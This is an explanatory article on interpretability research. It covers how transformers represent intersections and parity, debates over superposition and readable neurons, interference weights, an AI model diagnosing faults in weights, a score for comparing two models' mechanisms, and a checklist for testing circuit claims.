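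According to Beckmann and colleagues, the errors occur because the model stores vectors for 4,516 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. On unusually long rides far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the vector for a different intersection can become the strongest. The model then picks a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. This is usually harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors, and the model can recover its position from the previous few steps.

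To confirm this, they added the vector for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. In a harder test that forces the taxi to take unlikely turns, success rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. More than a quarter of those rides still failed, so a weak position signal is only part of the problem.

In the same analysis of a smaller model trained only on shortest routes, just 12.7 percent of intersections passed the accuracy test. The positive result for the first model is more convincing because the method doesn't find a good map in every transformer.

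Computing running parity is like navigating a city with two intersections, "even" and "odd". A transformer that fails on long strings might likewise represent both states correctly but fail to track which one it is in. Adriaensen and Maene extracted the right automaton from failing transformers, but they had matched it to the models only on short strings. Beckmann and colleagues' repair would be a stronger test, but in parity the state is the answer, so adding the correct state at the last bit gives the answer away. A researcher would have to add it partway through the string and see whether the model handles the remaining bits correctly.

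### Readable neurons and the weights between them

This crowding is called superposition. A network that needs more features than it has dimensions can store them along directions that overlap slightly. Many researchers came to believe that this makes individual neurons unreadable, because each would help represent several unrelated features, so they trained additional networks to separate the features.

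In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was a mistake. A neuron's activation in a recent language model can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

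Cammarata suggests that neurons seem to do unrelated things because their new uses develop from old ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one use.

Two more studies support parts of this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for two inputs that seem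 unrelated, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

The number of neurons someone would have to read also matters. In one mixture-of-experts model, Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8 percent of the neurons in the selected experts, and the loss rose by 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in loss for 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be harder to understand as a whole, even if their individual neurons are just as easy to read.

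Knowing what each neuron responds to isn't enough to identify the rule. The three ReLU units that compute three-bit parity from the number of ones are easy to interpret. One responds to at least one 1, another to at least two, and the third only to three. Output weights of 1, −2 and 2 make the circuit compute parity, but the same units could compute majority with different weights, so a researcher has to read the weights as well.

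Superposition may cause more trouble there. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need to compress is greatest, but not in the feed-forward neurons. Even if that is right, neurons in one layer affect those in the next through the residual stream. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions and stored three features at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A neuron that writes the first feature would also affect any neuron that reads the second, with a strength of cos 120° = −0.5, even if the two features are unrelated.

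Researchers can calculate a "virtual weight" between any two features by following the path from one to the other through the residual stream. A large virtual weight isn't necessarily part of a mechanism, because it may join two features that never occur together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls these connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study the problem, and they score each weight by the size of its effect on the output and by whether that effect helps the model. If researchers could reliably identify the interference weights, they might be able to delete them and read the mechanism from the weights that remain.

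This limits what follows from Cammarata's essay more than it refutes it. For a parity circuit, a spurious weight of −0.5 next to the true weights of 1, −2 and 2 would be enough to suggest a different function, and only tests on real inputs would show which weights matter.

AI systems may be better than people at reading weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and no tools, and it recognized that the network had been trained on the game Breakout. Naming the game is much easier than explaining how the network plays it, but Astra went further in another experiment. It found a fault in the weights of the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B that made the model's reasoning loop, and changed 0.016 percent of those weights. The model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9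 to 48.1 percent. Astra achieved this by accurately diagnosing one fault, without a full account of how the model does mathematics.

Some interpretability researchers have moved towards such limited goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down completely into understandable parts. The team now puts more effort into work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

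### Comparing two models without naming their algorithm

Because one network can have several explanations, Sun and Toneva ask the easier question of whether two models work in the same way, whatever that way is. They consider two explanations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

To apply it, they make many variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect how it solves the task. They then take two variants of the first model and one of the second, and check whether the two from the same model have more similar activations. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. They repeat the comparison with the models' roles reversed. If s is the number of times the variants of the same model were closer after n such rounds, the score is

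1 − |s/n − 1|.

After 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If the two models work alike, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s is about 100 and the score is near 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, s is 200 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on transformers whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether ten numbers contain each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of models with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting solution averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two different solutions are.

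Sun and Toneva tested pretrained models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

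They also prove how far similar activations can support such a conclusion. If d is the distance between two models' activations, the distance between their explanations is at least

(d − slack) / (L + 1).

The slack covers differences between the models' answers and imperfections in the linear description. L measures how much a small change in a circuit can change the activations. With d = 0.5, slack of 0.1 and L = 1, the explanations are at least 0.2 apart. Conversely, similar activations imply similar explanations only if each explanation is specific. "It computes parity" fits both a counting model and a tree, so two models that share this explanation may still compute parity differently.

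For parity, researchers could compare a trained transformer with hand-built ones, some that count and some that use a tree. A high score with one group and a low score with the other would suggest which method the trained model learned, even if nobody had yet found the count or the block parities inside it. Some of the original ambiguity would remain, because researchers have to know which parts of the trained model are irrelevant to make variants of it, and more than one circuit may account for its answers.

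### Tests for a claim that the rule is here

The arguments above suggest a way to test the claim that a certain layer of a transformer computes parity from the count of ones.

1. **Fix the claim first.** It should name the variable, the layer, the positions and the type of map, and say whether it explains the model's scores or only its answers. If the researcher chooses these afterwards, one of many possible combinations may fit by chance.

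2. **Check that the map fails where it should.** The same map should not find parity in the embeddings or in an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues ran this kind of control. A linear readout recovered the positions of Manhattan's intersections almost perfectly from the trained model (R² = 0.988), but much less accurately from a random one.

3. **Try the method on networks with a known answer.** The hand-built parity transformers are suitable for this, and they should include some that don't count. McCoy and colleagues did the equivalent with networks they had designed, and their method succeeded on new pairings only in those that really combined elements with positions. A Fourier peak would fail this test as evidence of modular arithmetic, since number frequencies alone can produce one.

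4. **Use new strings on which rival explanations disagree.** A random sample contains few strings with very many or very few ones, and those are where a learned table of counts is most likely to fail. It also helps to repeat the analysis on several trained models, because successful runs can arrange their activations differently.

5. **Predict the result of every edit, including those that should change nothing.** Parity has only two answers, so an edit that merely scrambles the activation will flip the answer about half the time. A two-step move along the count line, which should leave the answer alone, is therefore needed as well as a one-step move. Edits of the same size in random directions show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model.

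6. **Replace the layer and compare the mistakes.** The researcher can calculate the layer's activations from the explanation alone and let the rest of the model continue. If the original model is right on 90 percent of strings, an exact parity rule agrees with it on 90 percent and predicts none of its errors. An explanation of what this particular model does should also get the other 10 percent wrong.
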